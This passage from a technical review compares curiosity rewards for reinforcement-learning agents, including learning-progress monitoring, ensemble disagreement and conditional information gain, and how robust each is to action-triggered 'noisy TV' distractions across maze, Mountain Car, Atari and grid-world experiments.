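Learning Progress Monitoring, Hou and colleagues' method, avoids testing the model on an observation it has just trained on. It uses two networks. The dynamics model predicts the next observation. The error model predicts how large the dynamics model's error would have been before its latest update. If $e$ is the mean squared error, the reward is

$$r = \mathbb{E}[\log e_{\text{previous model}}] - \log e_{\text{current model}}.$$

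If the error model predicts a squared error of 0.04 and the updated dynamics model achieves 0.02, the agent receives a reward of $\log 2$, or 0.69. On static, the update doesn't reduce the error, so the reward averages zero once the error model has learned to predict the size of that error. Because the reward is logarithmic, halving a tiny error earns as much as halving a large one. This could keep an agent improving predictions that are already good enough, though in the digits test the reward for the predictable picture had faded after about 150 steps, and the reward for the random pictures faded just as fast.

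The method resembles Schmidhuber's confidence module of 1991, which also estimated the model's usual error and rewarded reductions in that error. Hou and colleagues also prove that, under assumptions that include bell-shaped noise, the reward is at least a fixed fraction of the information gain and is zero when the information gain is zero. They describe the reward as a monotone indicator of information gain, but the theorem does not prove this, because it does not rule out a large reward for an observation that taught the agent very little.

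They tested the method in a 3D maze of three rooms with 2,176 states an agent could visit, using ten seeds and no outside reward. In the version with passive noise, one wall showed random pixels at every step. In the action-triggered version, standing idle replaced the agent's whole view with a random photograph. Their agent visited 1,434 states with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs, more than any rival in each case. Its average over all three versions implies that it visited about 1,269 states in the version without noise, slightly fewer than the memory-based agent's 1,276. Noise is unlikely to have helped it explore, yet it visited more states with noise than without, so differences of this size may be mostly luck.

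A second test used Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The agent had an extra control that, when set above zero, froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. Hou and colleagues divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many each agent visited. The table shows results for six of the seven rewards they compared, with five seeds each.

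| Reward | Coverage without noise (%) | Coverage with action-triggered noise (%) | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5 ± 9.1 | 67.0 ± 14.6 | 12.4 |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2 ± 2.0 | 61.0 ± 5.0 | 33.1 |
| Distance to remembered observations | 82.2 ± 13.6 | 53.5 ± 10.5 | 34.9 |
| Random network distillation | 45.5 ± 14.5 | 28.0 ± 10.1 | 38.5 |
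| Error minus estimated variance | 33.0 ± 12.3 | 13.2 ± 4.6 | 60.0 |
| Error on inverse-dynamics features | 90.9 ± 5.1 | 12.8 ± 3.2 | 85.9 |

Noise reduced performance most for the reward based on inverse-dynamics features, as expected when the agent controls the noise. Subtracting variance also did poorly, which is more surprising because the method was designed for action-triggered noise. However, it also had the lowest coverage without noise, so the network may have been badly suited to this task.

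The drops reflect time lost while the car was frozen, as well as any attraction to noise. An agent that set the extra control at random would freeze the car about half the time, so it would visit fewer bins even if it weren't attracted to the random numbers. A comparison with an agent that had no curiosity reward would have shown how much of each drop came from lost time.

Hou and colleagues also ran tests on three Atari games, using 128 seeds and the normal game score as an outside reward. They added two idle actions to each game, and in the noisy version an idle action could again replace the screen with a random photograph. With Learning Progress Monitoring, the score fell by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and rose by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. With a different novelty bonus, which had scored highest in ordinary Space Invaders, the score fell to zero. Agents had an extra reason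 to avoid the noise in these games because they scored no points while looking at photographs.

### Disagreement among several models

Another way to separate ignorance from noise is to train several models, called an ensemble, and reward the agent where their forecasts differ. With models $f_1, \dots, f_M$ that each predict $d$ numbers, the reward is the average variance between them:

$$r = \frac1d \sum_{i=1}^{d} \operatorname{Var}_k\bigl[f_k(s,a)_i\bigr].$$

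The models start with different random weights, so their predictions differ for places the agent has rarely visited. On the eight-channel television, they should all eventually give each channel a probability of 1/8. The variance between their predictions is then zero, however large their shared error. This is a rough version of KL-KSA, in which an action also has value only if the agent's hypotheses make different predictions about it.

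The models take time to agree. If each one estimated the probability that a fair coin lands heads from its own $n$ tosses, the variance between their estimates would be $0.25/n$, which is 0.025 after ten tosses and 0.0025 after a hundred. An agent may therefore be drawn to noise only at first.

Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, extend this idea. Their agent learns a model of the world and plans by imagining 15 steps ahead. Plain disagreement rewards each imagined step separately, so a plan can collect the same reward repeatedly by returning to one uncertain corner. Conditional Information Gain, or CIG, reduces the reward for a step if earlier steps in the plan would already have resolved the same disagreement:

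$$r_t = \log\bigl(K_{tt} + \sigma^2 d - \text{overlap with earlier steps}\bigr).$$

Here $K_{tt}$ is the disagreement at step $t$ and $\sigma^2 d$ is a single estimate of the noise for the whole environment. Suppose the disagreement is 8 and the noise term is 1. The first visit earns $\log 9$, or 2.20. If the models disagree in exactly the same way on a second visit, the formula subtracts an overlap of $8^2/9 = 7.11$, which leaves $\log 1.89$, or 0.64. A second step where they disagree by the same amount about something unrelated still earns 2.20. When all the models agree, the reward is $\log 1$, or zero.

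Joseph and colleagues compared seven rewards on twelve tasks with five seeds each, using the same world model and no outside reward. Five of the tasks had noise triggered by the agent's actions. Three of these were puzzles in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with doors, keys and boxes. In two of them, the "drop" action randomly recoloured the floor in the agent's view. In the third, the agent needed to recognise the green goal tile on the floor, so the action recoloured an orb instead. The score was the number of episodes in which the agent happened to complete the puzzle.

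Five of the seven rewards led to almost no successes on any of the noisy puzzles. These included random network distillation, prediction error on inverse-dynamics features and a reward for visiting the widest possible spread of states. Only plain disagreement and CIG still produced successes, and CIG produced more. Without the noise, the reward for a wide spread of states had produced about twice as many successes as CIG on one puzzle.

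One of the five rewards that failed did use an ensemble, multiplying the models' disagreement by an episodic bonus for observations unlike others in the same episode. New floor colours earn a large episodic bonus, which may have magnified any small disagreement that remained. The episodic bonus also failed on its own, but this is weak evidence about its resistance to noise because it was among the worst performers on the clean puzzles too. Joseph and colleagues think that 15 imagined steps are too few for the episodic bonus to work.

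Results on the other two noisy tasks were less clear-cut. In one, a four-legged robot explored a maze whose walls changed colour whenever one of its controls went above a threshold. The CIG agent covered almost as much of the maze as it had without noise. The plain disagreement agent lost some coverage, and the agent rewarded for prediction error on inverse-dynamics features stalled near the start. The random network distillation agent also stalled there, but it had done so without noise too.

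In the last task, a robot arm pressed buttons on a 3 × 3 board with 512 possible patterns of lights. Pressing the centre button gave the arm new colours. Random network distillation kept most of its coverage. The reward that multiplied disagreement by the episodic bonus did better than it had without noise and beat all the others, an improvement Joseph and colleagues cannot explain. The noise may have done less harm here because pressing the centre button also changes the pattern of lights, so an agent that pressed it for the colours would still explore the puzzle. Similarly, the agent in Bowling may have scored points while seeking the flashing scoreboard.

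### Why verdicts on ensembles differ

The 2022 paper on subtracting variance argues that ensembles cannot reliably resist random observations, but Joseph and colleagues call ensemble disagreement "immune to the distractor by construction". Both used noise that the agent could trigger, so the difference between passive and action-triggered noise cannot explain the conflict.

The appearance of the noise might explain the different results. Hou and colleagues replace the observation with a random photograph, a test they say they took from the 2022 paper. A photograph hides the agent's surroundings and contains thousands of unpredictable pixels. In the 2026 tests, only the floor, walls or orb change colour, so the layout of the room stays visible and the models' predictions need to agree only on the average of a few colours.

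Each new photograph can also make the models disagree at the next step, even if they have all learned that the photographs are random. They then have to predict what follows from an input they have never seen, and networks often disagree about unfamiliar inputs. A model with a good memory could base its prediction on inputs from before the photograph appeared. The world model in the 2026 tests carries information from one step to the next, so this problem may affect it less than an ensemble that receives only the current image.

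Training length probably contributes too. In the 2026 maze test, the agent trained for about 2.5 million steps, which gives the five models' predictions ample time to converge on the random colours. The same ensemble could look easily distracted in a short run. To test this, researchers would need to measure how much the models' predictions about the noise differ at each stage of training, and whether the difference falls to zero. They would also need to run the same ensemble with photographs and with coloured floors, since existing tests change the noise, the model and the length of training at once.

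The conflict is partly about what counts as resisting noise. In Mountain Car, the ensemble lost a third of its coverage, but it still had the second-highest coverage under noise, and the six-point gap between it and Learning Progress Monitoring was well within the variation between seeds. Plain disagreement also lost some coverage in the 2026 robot maze. The two groups' measurements are therefore compatible. Ensembles seem to resist action-triggered noise much better than prediction error does, but they are not immune to it.

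Some comparisons have also left out ensembles because they take too much computation. Bhaskara and Wang omitted them from the grid experiment because they wanted rewards that need only one world model. In Joseph and colleagues' design, the five models are small networks that share one large world model, which does most of the computing, so the ensemble adds little computation. But all five depend on what the shared model represents. If it leaves out something worth learning, their predictions can match even though none of them has learned it.

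### Choosing what to see and how to learn

Some of these tests did let the agent alter its observations. In one, standing idle replaces the agent's whole view with a photograph while the world stays the same. This is in effect a delusion box with one fixed program, and it goes further than the earlier test that covered a quarter of the view. Hou and colleagues present it as a simulated television and don't claim that it applies to an agent with general control over its sensors.

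None of these experiments let the agent choose what the television showed. Letting it choose would be a much harder test. An agent rewarded for learning progress or disagreement soon stops earning reward from random photographs, but it would keep earning reward from the television that reshuffles its channels every hour. With random network distillation, any stream of unfamiliar pictures would be enough to keep the agent rewarded.

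In these tests, the agent also had no way to tamper with its learning process. It could not erase the world model's memory, change the critic's estimates or make the members of an ensemble disagree again. It could influence learning only by choosing what to observe, but this could still let it earn reward by relearning patterns the model had forgotten. The world model in Bhaskara and Wang's grid was vulnerable to such forgetting because it trained only on the latest observation. Even so, the agent with the learned critic ended with the most accurate model of any agent without access to the true noise, so any reward it may have earned by relearning old patterns didn't stop the model from improving.

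Most of the published scores count states visited or tasks completed, not how often the agent triggered the noise, so an agent that maintains its score might be ignoring the noise or might be triggering it often with little effect on the score. None of these agents could build a new source of noise, because their environments contained no parts for one.

A small change to Hou and colleagues' maze would address the most important gap. The agent could have two idle actions, one that shows random photographs and another that shows the channels of the reshuffling television. If the theory of learning progress is right, the agent should soon stop choosing the photographs but keep returning to the television after each shuffle. Counting how often it used each action would show its preference more directly than measuring coverage.
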